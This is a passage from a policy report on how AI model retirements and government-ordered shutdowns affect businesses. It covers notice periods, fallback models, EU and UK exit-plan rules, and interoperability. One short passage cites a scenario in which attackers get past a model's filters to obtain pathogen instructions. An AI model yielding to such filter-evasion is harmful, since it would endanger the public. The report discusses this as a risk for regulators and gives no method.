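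Two researchers then independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions but judged only 62 percent of the commits to be real migrations. The others mostly updated a list of models or mentioned the old one in passing. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted for them. This raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72 to 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

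Half of the replacements came more than 39 days after the shutdown. Of those made after the shutdown, only 27 percent came within a month and 55 percent within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones.

A late replacement doesn't always mean that a product was broken. Of the late replacements that the two researchers confirmed, 40 percent fixed a failure in a product, 45 percent were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent tidied up lists of models. Some of the projects may not have been in use, and some programmers may not have described what had gone wrong.

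Other failures went unnoticed because the code returned an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer when the model was missing. This happened in about 8 percent of the confirmed migrations. One dog-breed app identified every user's dog as a golden retriever. A regulator that counted complaints after a shutdown would miss these failures.

### How much the length of notice matters

Projects that used Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, were late in 89 percent of cases. The figure was 66 percent for OpenAI, which usually gave about six months, and only about 14 percent when OpenAI closed its Assistants API after a year's notice. Results for individual retirements are less tidy:

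| What the developer retired | Notice in days | Replaced after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimates that making the notice period about 2.7 times longer cuts the odds of a late replacement by roughly three-quarters. If 89 percent are late with two months' notice, this implies about 65 percent with six months and 42 percent with a year. But Kim treats thousands of commits as separate evidence, although they come from only about a dozen retirements. When Kim compared retirements instead of commits, longer notice was still associated with fewer late replacements, but the link was weaker and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.06).

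Much of the apparent benefit comes from the Assistants API, which was an unusual case. It was a set of tools for building chat assistants, not a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name. A team that expects weeks of rewriting has more reason to start early. Customers also had more than a year's warning, because OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to close the API in 2026. If a developer gave a year's notice for an ordinary model, probably more than 14 percent of businesses would be late.

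How firm the date is may also matter. Google first listed only an "earliest" date for retiring Gemini 2.0 Flash, then set the shutdown for 31 March 2026 and later postponed it to 1 June. Between 23 and 29 projects left the model each week from February to July, with no rush before the deadline and no surge in fixes after it. By contrast, after three Anthropic retirements with firm dates and 60 days' notice, fixes arrived in the first week at 25 times the earlier rate. Kim could not tell whether Google had shut the model down gradually or few of these projects still needed it.

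### How much work a replacement took

Most replacements were small. The median one changed two files and added 14 lines of code. In 94 percent of cases programmers had to edit the program itself, because they had written the model's name directly into the code instead of keeping it in a settings file. The name was usually in one place, but 26 percent of replacements changed it in three or more files.

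Effort depended on what the product did. Projects that only sent the model instructions and text, 78 percent of the total, added a median of 6 lines. The median was 63 lines for agents and 155 for products that looked up documents for the model to use. It was 693 for the 2 percent of projects with fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning does not carry over to a new model. Yet the projects with the most work were not much more likely to start before the shutdown. The line counts leave out testing, which could easily take longer than the edits.

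Of the projects that named their new model, 8 percent had moved to a different developer. Another 16 percent added a second developer's model and kept the first developer's, and most of the rest switched to a newer model from the same developer. These figures help estimate how businesses would respond if a regulator revoked one model, but if it revoked the developer's licence, most of these projects would lose their replacement model too.

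Kim's sample is also limited to public code, which includes many hobby projects, and a bank's programmers may watch shutdown dates more carefully. Some biases run in the opposite direction, since the data omit projects that their owners abandoned after the model disappeared. They also omit businesses that kept the model's name in a private settings file and changed it in a minute. The study therefore probably overstates how often people write the name into their code, and it may overstate how many are late. Its strongest finding is that many people miss a deadline even when the necessary change is tiny.

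### The mass shutdown of October 2026

OpenAI announced its largest retirement so far on 22 April 2026 and carried it out six months later, on 23 October, too late for Kim's study. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the 17 model names, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 and six entries for fine-tuned models. Four days after the shutdown, Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that it had gone ahead, but did not say how many products had broken. If OpenAI's earlier retirements are a guide, around two-thirds of the projects that needed to switch would have been late. Repeating Kim's search in a few months would show whether they were.

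Notice helps only if customers have a suitable substitute to adopt during the notice period, so more time would not have been enough for businesses with fine-tuned models. OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages, and after 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new jobs. Digital Matters notes that businesses that fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 have no newer OpenAI model to retrain. A law firm that had fine-tuned one of them on its own contracts, for example, would have to change developers or use a model that isn't fine-tuned.

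### The cost of notice that businesses ignore

The cost model can include businesses that wait. Let f be the share of the daily losses that falls on businesses that do nothing until the shutdown and then need t days to switch. Giving notice then costs h·t + f·N·c·t, the harm during the notice period plus the losses from the outage afterwards.

The table applies this to the earlier 120-day case, with expected harm of $5 million a day and business losses of $20 million a day.

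| Policy | Harm while the model runs | Outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days' notice, everyone switches in time | $600m | $0 | $600m |
| 120 days' notice, 32% wait | $600m | $768m | $1,368m |
| 120 days' notice, 80% wait | $600m | $1,920m | $2,520m |
| One year's notice, 14% wait | $1,825m | $336m | $2,161m |
| Immediate withdrawal | $0 | $2,400m | $2,400m |
| Never revoking | $1,825m | $0 | $1,825m |

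If 80 percent wait, notice is the worst of these policies. It costs more than never revoking, so a regulator comparing the two would leave the model running. It even costs more than immediate withdrawal, because the public bears four months of extra risk and most businesses are still disrupted. Notice costs less than never revoking only if businesses responsible for less than 51 percent of the losses wait.

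Kim's results don't show which side of that line is realistic. The 80 percent figure counts everyone who switched late, but only 40 percent of the late changes were clearly repairs. Multiplying the two gives 32 percent, and at that rate notice is still worth giving. Large companies may also prepare better than the owners of small public projects, and news of a government revocation would be harder to miss than an email about a routine retirement. But some businesses might delay because they expect the government to reverse its decision, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

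A longer notice period does not solve this problem for a dangerous model. In the example, businesses would stop using the model after a year anyway, so a year's notice allows as much harm as never revoking it, and also causes an outage for any business that has not switched by then. A period long enough to work well for routine retirements could be far too long in an emergency.

When more businesses wait, a regulator should also give notice in fewer cases. Notice costs less than immediate withdrawal only when the expected daily harm, h, is below (1 − f)·N·c, where f is the share of businesses that wait. If 80 percent wait, that limit falls from $20 million a day to $4 million.

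### A rule with two speeds

A law could therefore set a long minimum for commercial retirements and none for dangerous models.

For commercial retirements, six months would be a reasonable minimum, since OpenAI and Amazon already promise it for most models. A year would suit models that support critical functions, though the evidence for a year comes mainly from the Assistants API. The rule should cover redirecting users to a different model, or a developer could avoid giving notice by never officially shutting a model down. It should also cover cutting off individual customers for business reasons, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. The developer should have to name a firm date, and vendors and cloud providers should have to pass that date on to their own customers.

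For a dangerous model, the regulator should be free to choose any notice period, including zero. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how many businesses would switch in time. Developers can supply part of this estimate because they can see which accounts still use a model. They could report the remaining use each month and contact the largest users who have not begun to switch.

The warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Kim found projects whose programmers learned of a retirement only when their calls to the model failed, and notes that an email is little use if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in the information that software can request about a model, after a customer asked for this on its forum in June. But a business sees the date only if its software requests it. Kim suggests putting a warning in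 every response from a model due for retirement, so that it appears in the running product's logs. Programmers could also set their tools to block the release of new software that names a model close to its shutdown date.

Some people will ignore these warnings too. Kim cites earlier research showing that programmers who use the Java programming language largely ignore warnings about outdated components. A practice shutdown is much harder to ignore. GitHub (2026) scheduled two, on 16 and 23 July 2026, before it closed GitHub Models on 30 July. The service gave programmers access to many companies' models. During each practice shutdown, requests were to return errors for a short time before service resumed.

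GitHub's first practice shutdown came only two weeks before the closure. A developer giving six months' notice could begin practice shutdowns after three months, starting with ten minutes and working up to a full day. Operators of critical functions would need to agree on the times in advance and have staff ready. In the example, an hour-long shutdown would cost businesses at most about $0.8 million, and would save $24 million for each percentage point it cut from the share of businesses that wait. Practice shutdowns would also reveal some of the hidden failures if businesses checked their products' answers as well as whether the products were running.

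### The cost of keeping old models

Developers would object that old models take up computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason in September when it limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users. A six-month minimum would be especially awkward for Google, which launched three versions of its Flash model between July and September 2026. It would have to keep all three running for customers who might not notice the difference. The rule could let customers agree in advance to automatic upgrades, so that developers would owe the full notice period only to those who declined.

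Higher prices could cover much of the remaining cost. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Amazon Bedrock before September 2026, a developer can charge more during a final period of at least three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price in that period is $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Barking Iguana's blog post *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. Google's standard prices for Gemini 4 Carbon, a much newer model, are $4 and $20. A surcharge also gives customers a reason to switch before the deadline. But the law would need to cap the surcharge, because a business that cannot switch in time would have to pay almost any price.

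Kim argues that developers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since most customers stay with the same company anyway. The same finding suggests that competition won't push developers to give longer notice, because those that give only 60 days also lose few customers.

### Leaving a dangerous model in use

Notice of a safety withdrawal leaves people exposed for longer. It can also add to the danger, because attackers learn that the model has a weakness and that they have limited time to exploit it. The regulator could keep the technical details secret and have the developer restrict the model until the shutdown. In the earlier example, a filter that removed four-fifths of the harm reduced the cost of a 120-day notice period to $180 million.

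But a good filter also makes late businesses a bigger obstacle to revocation. Leaving the filtered model in use for the whole year costs about $548 million. Shutting it down after 120 days costs less only if the businesses that wait account for less than about 15 percent of the losses. A regulator that expected a larger share to wait would keep the filter and never revoke the model, which is safe only if the filter keeps working.

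### Notice as a legal shield

A guaranteed notice period might also make urgent orders harder to defend. Suppose a law guarantees six months' notice and a regulator then orders a shutdown within a day. The developer, or a business that had signed contracts relying on that guarantee, could ask a court to delay the order. Even if they eventually lost, the delay could defeat the order's purpose.

The statute could prevent most of this by exempting government orders and a developer's own emergency suspensions from the notice period. It should also bar courts from treating the notice period as a reason to postpone either. Contracts between developers and their customers should include the same exception. OpenAI's policy already has an exception for "safety or compliance concerns", but OpenAI decides when it applies. Under a mandatory rule, the regulator should be able to check the developer's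 evidence that the exception applies.

Clear wording would not stop businesses from getting used to long notice. If every retirement comes with six months' warning, businesses may see maintaining a tested substitute as a waste of money, and fewer would then be ready for an emergency order. Regular retirements could instead give businesses practice at switching, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among 85 projects in Kim's data that went through at least two retirements, 73 percent of replacements were late the first time, and the same share were late on later occasions. The later ones did come sooner after the shutdown, with a median of 22 days instead of 45. If experience also halved the 120-day switching time, immediate withdrawal would cost $1,200 million, less than the $1,825 million cost of never revoking, and the regulator could credibly threaten to revoke the model without notice.

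## Fallback models and exit plans

A business with a tested substitute ready can keep its product running even if it loses its main model without notice. If enough businesses had a fallback, a regulator could order an immediate shutdown instead of relying on a notice period that many of them would ignore. But a business can lose its fallback along with its main model. An older version from the same developer helps if a government withdraws only the newest model, but not if it revokes the developer's licence.

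### What each fallback survives

A suspension can cover one model, every model from one developer, or a whole class of models, such as those that share a fault or exceed some level of hacking ability. For safety-critical customers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier model, non-AI software or human operators. A business could also use a smaller model from the same developer, a rival's model, or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running on its own hardware.

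| Fallback | If one model is unavailable | If all of one developer's models are | If a whole class is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Works unless it shares the fault | Fails | Works only if the class excludes older models |
| Smaller model from the same developer | Works unless it shares the fault | Fails | Works only if the class excludes weaker models |
| Rival's hosted model | Works unless it shares the fault | Works if the rival has capacity | Works only if it is outside the class |
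| Self-hosted open-weight model | Works unless it shares the fault | Works | Keeps running, but using it may be illegal |
| Staff or older software | Works | Works | Works, usually at lower volume |

An earlier version is usually the easiest fallback to adopt, as Fable 5's users found with Opus 4.8. But it is temporary, because the developer will probably retire it before the newer model. A smaller model may lack a dangerous ability because it is less capable, but it may also be unfit for harder work, such as handling the shops' refunds.

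Self-hosting gives the most independence from developers but requires hardware. Kilo (2026), a company that sells a coding tool, notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a single 80-gigabyte AI chip and the smaller one runs on a laptop. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill twenty such chips. A firm that uses a model to sort email could easily afford a self-hosted fallback, but a firm that needs a model close to the best available might not be able to.

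If a government suspended a whole class of hosted models, private copies of similar open-weight models would still work, though a bank would have to stop using its copy if the order covered use as well as supply. If the order covered only supply, businesses might switch to open-weight models with the same fault and weaker safeguards, and the suspension would achieve little.

Staff and older software can keep working during any kind of suspension, because neither depends on an AI model. But staff are an option only if the business still employs people who can do the work, and they are much slower than a model. Suppose a bank's model reviews 20,000 suspicious card payments a night, and the bank has 30 trained staff who can each check 100. Together they could check 3,000, or 15 percent. The bank could give them the largest payments, but it would need a rule for the other 17,000, such as blocking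 them all until morning.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that for a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it can be safer to limit AI's role in the first place than to rely on even a good fallback.

#### Cursor's deadline

Cursor, a popular coding tool, looked likely to be a real test of a fallback built on open weights. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, that it planned to stop supplying the tool with models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service. Kilo later wrote that Cursor "survived the OpenAI cutoff" because it had built its own model, Composer 2.5, on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

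The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and that on 2 December the two companies agreed to keep OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Besides Composer, Cursor had offered Grok 4.5 since July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. But its customers never had to rely on these alternatives, so the case is not evidence that a self-hosted fallback works.

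The episode may even discourage preparation. Teams that spent the autumn moving their work off OpenAI's models did so unnecessarily, since ignoring the announcement would have done them no harm. Some of the programmers involved will probably take the next deadline less seriously.

### Faults that models share

A fallback model must not share the fault that led to the suspension. If the fault lies with the developer, for example because it hid security breaches, a model from any other developer can serve as the fallback. But somebody has to check the substitute for the same fault if the problem is in the model itself.

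In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about the pathogen instructions, the attackers get past the model's filters with a method they developed on a leaked model from another company. The same method might work on other developers' models, so the developer, its competitors and regulators hold emergency meetings on whether to withdraw those as well. If customers had already switched to one of those models, the shutdown would have moved the danger to the replacement.

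The best large-scale evidence on shared faults concerns ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33 percent of the time. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent by chance.

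In the 71-model comparison, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. A business that replaces one highly accurate model with another may therefore get many of the same mistakes, even if the new model comes from a different company.

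Two models sold under different names could share the same weights, so a business choosing a fallback should ask what the model was built on. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The study also simulated hiring. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap does not measure mistakes alone. But if a regulator withdrew a hiring model for unfairly rejecting people, its replacement might reject many of the same people.

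Models that give the same wrong answers in an exam may not share dangerous behaviour. Two models can make the same chemistry mistake because a question is misleading, which is little evidence of whether both would deceive the people who oversee them. The models in the study are also old. Anthropic's tests after the suspension of Fable 5 provide more direct evidence, because some of the most obvious substitutes found the same software vulnerabilities.

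A fallback that behaves like the old model is easier to adopt, so a business should want a close match for routine outages. For a safety suspension, it may be better off with a weaker or very different model, so the operator of a critical function may need one fallback of each kind.

### Testing and permission

A business also has to know that the fallback can do the job the business needs. Suppose the bank screens a million card payments a night, and its model and its fallback disagree about 0.5 percent of them. On the first night after a switch, the bank would treat 5,000 payments differently, and some honest customers would have their cards blocked. The bank can find these differences before it switches by running both models on the same payments and acting only on the current model's answers.

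Tests go out of date because the bank may change its instructions, or the fallback's developer may replace the model without the bank noticing, as Google does when it redirects calls. The bank can keep a fallback ready by sending it a small part of the real work, perhaps 5 percent, all year. This costs more than an annual test, partly because the bank has to maintain instructions for two models, but it reveals problems that the bank can fix while the first model is still available.

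The business must also be allowed to use the fallback. A hospital may need permission to send patients' records to a new company, and the Pentagon had to approve the security of each model that replaced Claude. These approvals can take longer than the programming, so a business should get them in advance. An emergency order could waive some of them, but it would be unwise to waive the rules that protect patients' records just because hospitals had not prepared.

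### When rivals run short of computing capacity

Each business may have a good fallback, but they cannot all switch at once if rival developers lack the chips to serve them. Suppose a regulator suspends all the models of a developer that handles 40 percent of the country's AI traffic. Its rivals handle the other 60 percent and could serve 15 percent more traffic than they do now. They could take on 9 percentage points (15 percent of 60), which would leave 31 percent of the country's AI traffic unserved.

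To absorb all of the suspended developer's traffic, the rivals would need 67 percent headroom. In general, if the suspended developer's share of traffic is s, the others need headroom of s/(1 − s). Replacing a developer with 10 percent of traffic takes 11 percent headroom, while replacing one with 50 percent takes 100 percent. With 15 percent headroom, the rivals could fully replace a developer with up to 13 percent of traffic.

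Who gets the 9 points could decide whether the threat of revocation is credible. In the earlier 120-day case, businesses lost $20 million a day, so immediate withdrawal cost $2,400 million, compared with $1,825 million for never revoking. Suppose every business has a fallback it could move to in a day, but the rivals need 120 days to add capacity for the businesses they can't take at first. Critical uses make up a fifth of the suspended developer's traffic, or 8 points, but account for $8 million of the daily losses.

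| Who gets the 9 points | Critical traffic served | Cost of immediate withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever applies first | 1.8 of 8 points | $1,865m |
| Critical uses, then others | 8 of 8 points | $1,403m |

In the first row, critical uses get no more than their proportional share of the rivals' capacity. Immediate withdrawal is slightly worse than never revoking, so the regulator would leave the model running. If critical uses get capacity first, withdrawal is clearly better, even though the rivals serve the same amount of traffic. In practice, capacity might go to whoever pays most. A bank could outbid a games company, but a public hospital or an emergency call centre might not be able to.

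A regulator could use the register of critical uses to set the order of priority in advance. O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for developers, who would help safety-critical customers switch first. But the rival developer providing a fallback can't follow that order unless it knows which of its new customers are critical, such as hospitals. Each critical customer would therefore need an account with that developer, marked as critical, before the emergency.

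The rivals could also stretch their capacity if customers temporarily accepted smaller models. If these needed a third of the computing power, the 9 points would serve 27 points of traffic. The suspended developer's chips would meanwhile be idle. If it rented them from a cloud provider, the provider might be able to lease them to a rival, and a quarter of them would add another 10 points. This would take time, because the rival would have to trust the provider with its weights. A developer that owned its data centres might refuse to lease its chips to a rival unless the law compelled it.

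The shortage is mainly a problem when a regulator suspends a whole developer. If it suspends one model, the developer can use the same chips to serve another. This is probably one reason the loss of Fable 5 did not cause an obvious shortage. That case therefore does not show what would happen if all of Anthropic's models became unavailable.

There is little public evidence that an outage at one developer has overloaded another. Even if two services failed within the same hour, a shared supplier might be the cause. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) describes a global technology outage in November 2025 as a reminder of how much services depend on companies further down the supply chain. A fallback from a different developer could also fail in such an outage if it runs on the same cloud. Developers know how much traffic they gain when a competitor goes down, and a regulator could ask them for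 those figures.

### Exit plans in European finance

The idea that a business should prepare to lose its supplier is already law in European finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a firm must:

- keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, marking those that support critical or important functions;
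- consider, before signing a contract for such a function, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it for other work;
- write an exit plan for each technology service that supports such a function, test it sufficiently and review it periodically;
- identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

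A financial firm has these duties no matter who its supplier is. They should therefore apply to a bank that uses a hosted model to screen payments, even if regulators do not oversee the model's developer.

The Act also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm switches to an alternative. This works when a bank and its supplier end their contract for commercial reasons, but not when a government has ordered the developer to turn the model off. An exit plan that assumes six months of continued service could pass an audit and still fail on the first day of a suspension. DORA separately requires measures to maintain business continuity, and supervisors could insist that banks test those measures with no transition period.

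#### A power to make banks stop

DORA also allows a kind of revocation through orders to a supplier's customers. EU supervisors designate some technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier does not address the risks, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts.

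Before issuing such an order, regulators must consider whether it would threaten the continuity of a firm's business despite the firm's own efforts to avoid disruption. They must also give firms the time they need to carry out their exit plans. The statute thus makes the third premise of the argument about dependence, that a regulator weighs disruption against danger, a legal requirement. But it also reduces the disruption by requiring firms to have exit plans in advance. The kill-switch bill in the United States also provides for weighing disruption, but it doesn't firmly require preparations to reduce it, since the Secretary need only consider backups.

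The process is too slow for an emergency. Supervisors have up to three months after an inspection to make recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to respond. If a national authority then finds a bank's response inadequate, it warns the bank that an order may follow within 60 days. If every step takes the full time, about seven months pass before the order, and the bank still gets time to leave the supplier. The power is also meant for risks to financial firms, so it would be awkward to use against a model that screens payments well but helps people make pathogens.

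DORA's fines are modest. A critical supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act.

#### Whether the rules reach AI developers

EU supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers to financial firms on 18 November 2025. They started from the registers of suppliers that those firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This shows that a register of dependence across thousands of firms is feasible. Such a register may still miss a model inside a vendor's software unless firms also record their suppliers' suppliers.

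The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. All three sell access to AI models, and Google's parent company also develops its own. Specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet under direct oversight, but officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies were likely to be, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). For now, supervisors can examine a developer indirectly when a designated cloud company resells its models.

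Designation could itself interrupt access, because financial firms may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated. Even a subsidiary would not give supervisors full control, because they can inspect premises in another country only if the supplier consents and that country's authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the EU will have over American cloud providers. The same doubts would apply to American AI developers.

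The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Such suppliers accounted for about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that banks relying on the same few AI suppliers could face shared risks even if they used AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

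These findings justify exit plans but do not show whether the plans work. An AI regulator would benefit most from knowing how long banks took to move a critical function during a test, and how often the move failed. Supervisors could publish these figures without naming the banks.

#### Britain's critical third parties

Britain puts more of the duty on the supplier. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption and prepare for the end of its service, including an orderly transfer to a replacement. Banks must also plan how to exit important outsourcing contracts.

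In November 2026 the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The five include the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg, neither of which sells general-purpose AI models.

A supplier's duty to help with a transfer would be valuable in a revocation, when customers need to retrieve their fine-tuning examples and other records. But a developer that has just lost its licence may have few staff and little reason to help, so the regulator should require developers to make those records easy to export while they are still in business.

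### Whether small firms can comply

A large bank can employ a team to write and test exit plans. For a payments start-up with eight staff, the same work could take much of the year. DORA requires firms to manage supplier risk in proportion to their size and the importance of the service, and it exempts the smallest firms from having a formal strategy for supplier risk. But even those firms must still plan an exit where a service supports a critical function.

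A cheaper approach is to require the vendor between the developer and the small firm to maintain and test a fallback. If 2,000 shops use the same customer-service assistant and its vendor spends $100,000 a year on this work, the cost is $50 per shop. The shops couldn't do the work themselves because they can't see the vendor's code. The vendor would also have to tell them which tasks the fallback can't handle, such as refunds, so that they could have staff handle those tasks.

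Exempting all small businesses from exit plans would be risky, because some matter greatly to one industry, as Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary did. A sensible exemption would depend on how a business uses the model rather than how many employees it has. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot needs no exit plan, but a small company that runs an emergency call system does.

### Who should pay for spare capacity

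*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies are unlikely to pay for enough spare capacity by themselves. It describes resilience as a public good. Many people benefit from it, but the burden falls on those who slow their development, restrict their products or invest in standby capacity, so each company would prefer that others do so. The paper also cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. Contributions collapsed when participants did not know how much was needed, even among those who wanted the group to succeed. Companies would face similar uncertainty, because nobody knows in advance how much AI capacity a revocation would require.

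Downstream businesses have a further reason not to contribute, because a reserve can leave them worse off as a group. In the earlier example, the expectation of revocation cut a developer's chance of releasing a dangerous model from 20 percent to 5 percent. Without a reserve for critical uses, the regulator backs down, so businesses lose nothing and the public bears an expected harm of $365 million. If the reserve makes revocation credible, the public's expected harm falls to zero, but immediate withdrawal costs businesses $1,403 million in 5 percent of cases, an expected loss of about $70 million. Society as a whole gains about $295 million, minus the cost of the reserve and the developer's extra care.

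A business might pay for a fallback to protect itself from ordinary outages. It has less reason to pay for a national reserve that makes a shutdown more likely, so businesses would probably not fund one voluntarily. Charging them all for it would make users such as hospitals pay for a risk that the developer created.

A levy on developers seems fairer. It should rise faster than a developer's share of traffic, because so does the headroom others need to replace that developer. By the formula above, replacing a developer with 40 percent of the market takes six times as much headroom as replacing one with 10 percent. The levy would also offset some of the protection from revocation that a developer gains by growing. Businesses would still pay to test their own fallbacks, since only they can run the tests and they benefit from working fallbacks during ordinary outages.

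The reserve chips could do other work until they are needed. Developers use many chips for research and for training new models, and most of that work can wait a few weeks. A regulator could require every large developer to keep some of those chips ready to serve critical customers in an emergency. The developer would lose research time only when the regulator called on the reserve, and the levy could compensate it for that loss. Developers would have to rehearse the switch, because chips set up for training may not be ready to handle customers' requests within a day.

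Mengesha's main proposal could help check whether such promises are realistic. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in a public authority's registry, stating what they would do in specified emergencies and what resources they would commit. The authority could then see if, for example, forty hospitals were relying on the same spare capacity at one rival. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. One suggested reward for a good plan is more lenient treatment by regulators. That would be a poor choice here, because a developer could use its plan for coping with a revocation as an argument against being subjected to one.

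## Interoperability requirements

A fallback costs less to maintain when work moves easily from one model to another. An interoperability requirement would oblige developers to make this easier, for instance by accepting requests in a common format or letting customers take their data with them. How much time this would save depends on what a business has to move. The business needs a new connection (the request formats and the software around them) and its own material, such as instructions, stored data, fine-tuning examples and an agent's notes. It also needs the new model to behave in the ways its product relies on.

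### Moving the shops' assistant

Suppose a vendor supplies shops with a customer-service assistant that runs on another developer's model. If a government revokes that developer's licence, the vendor has to move to a rival's model.

When a company has to replace a model, its programmers start with the connection to the new one. Requests to different developers' models contain much the same information, including a list of tools the model may use, such as one that looks up an order. Developers arrange this information differently, but a program can convert between arrangements using fixed rules, as gateways already do. Tools already have a widely used common format, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted. A law could require developers to accept a common format for requests too, and an inspector could check compliance by sending requests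 in that format.

Small mismatches can still break a product. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings the old ones had accepted, so changing the model's name was not enough to restore service. About 7.5 percent of the commits in Kim's data mentioned changes to settings. Only about 3 percent were in code that already used a gateway or something similar. Repairs to that code were smaller but no more timely.

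Next, the vendor collects its material. It already has the assistant's instructions, because it sends them with every request, but the developer may be storing past conversations, the documents that the assistant searches, the fine-tuning examples and an agent's notes on returning shoppers. The developer can export all of these as files that another company can load. The fine-tuning does not carry over, so the vendor has to repeat it on the new model with the same examples, and the result may differ.

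The assistant may still behave differently with the new model. Suppose its instructions say to refund "small orders that arrive late" without asking staff. The old model treated anything under about $30 as small, and the shops got used to that. The new one refunds a $90 order. The vendor could not have exported the old threshold because it was never in any file, and no technical standard could settle how every model should interpret every sentence. The vendor has to replay a few thousand past conversations through the new model, with refunds turned off, and look for decisions that differ. Then it can write the $30 limit into the instructions and test again.

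### How well prompts carry over

A prompt is the set of instructions and examples that a business sends with a request. If old prompts work well on new models, testing should be quick. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how well prompts transfer between models, using seven models and eight benchmarks, mostly of programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.27 percent with a prompt written for GPT-4o and 98.37 percent with one tuned for o3.

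Their tool, PromptBridge, tries to close such gaps. It finds the best prompts for both models on some practice tasks, has GPT-5 describe how the two sets differ, and uses the description to rewrite other prompts. When they moved a prompt to o3, this raised the score on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, by 27 percent compared with the unadapted prompt. (If the government had suspended OpenAI's models, some other model would have to do GPT-5's part.)

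But these comparisons measure the new model against its own best performance. A business that has just lost its model will care more about whether the replacement matches the old one. The paper allows that comparison too, because it reports the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 3.1 70B (an open-weight model from Meta) solved at the first attempt.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3, old prompt | o3, adapted prompt | Llama, old prompt | Llama, adapted prompt |
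|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
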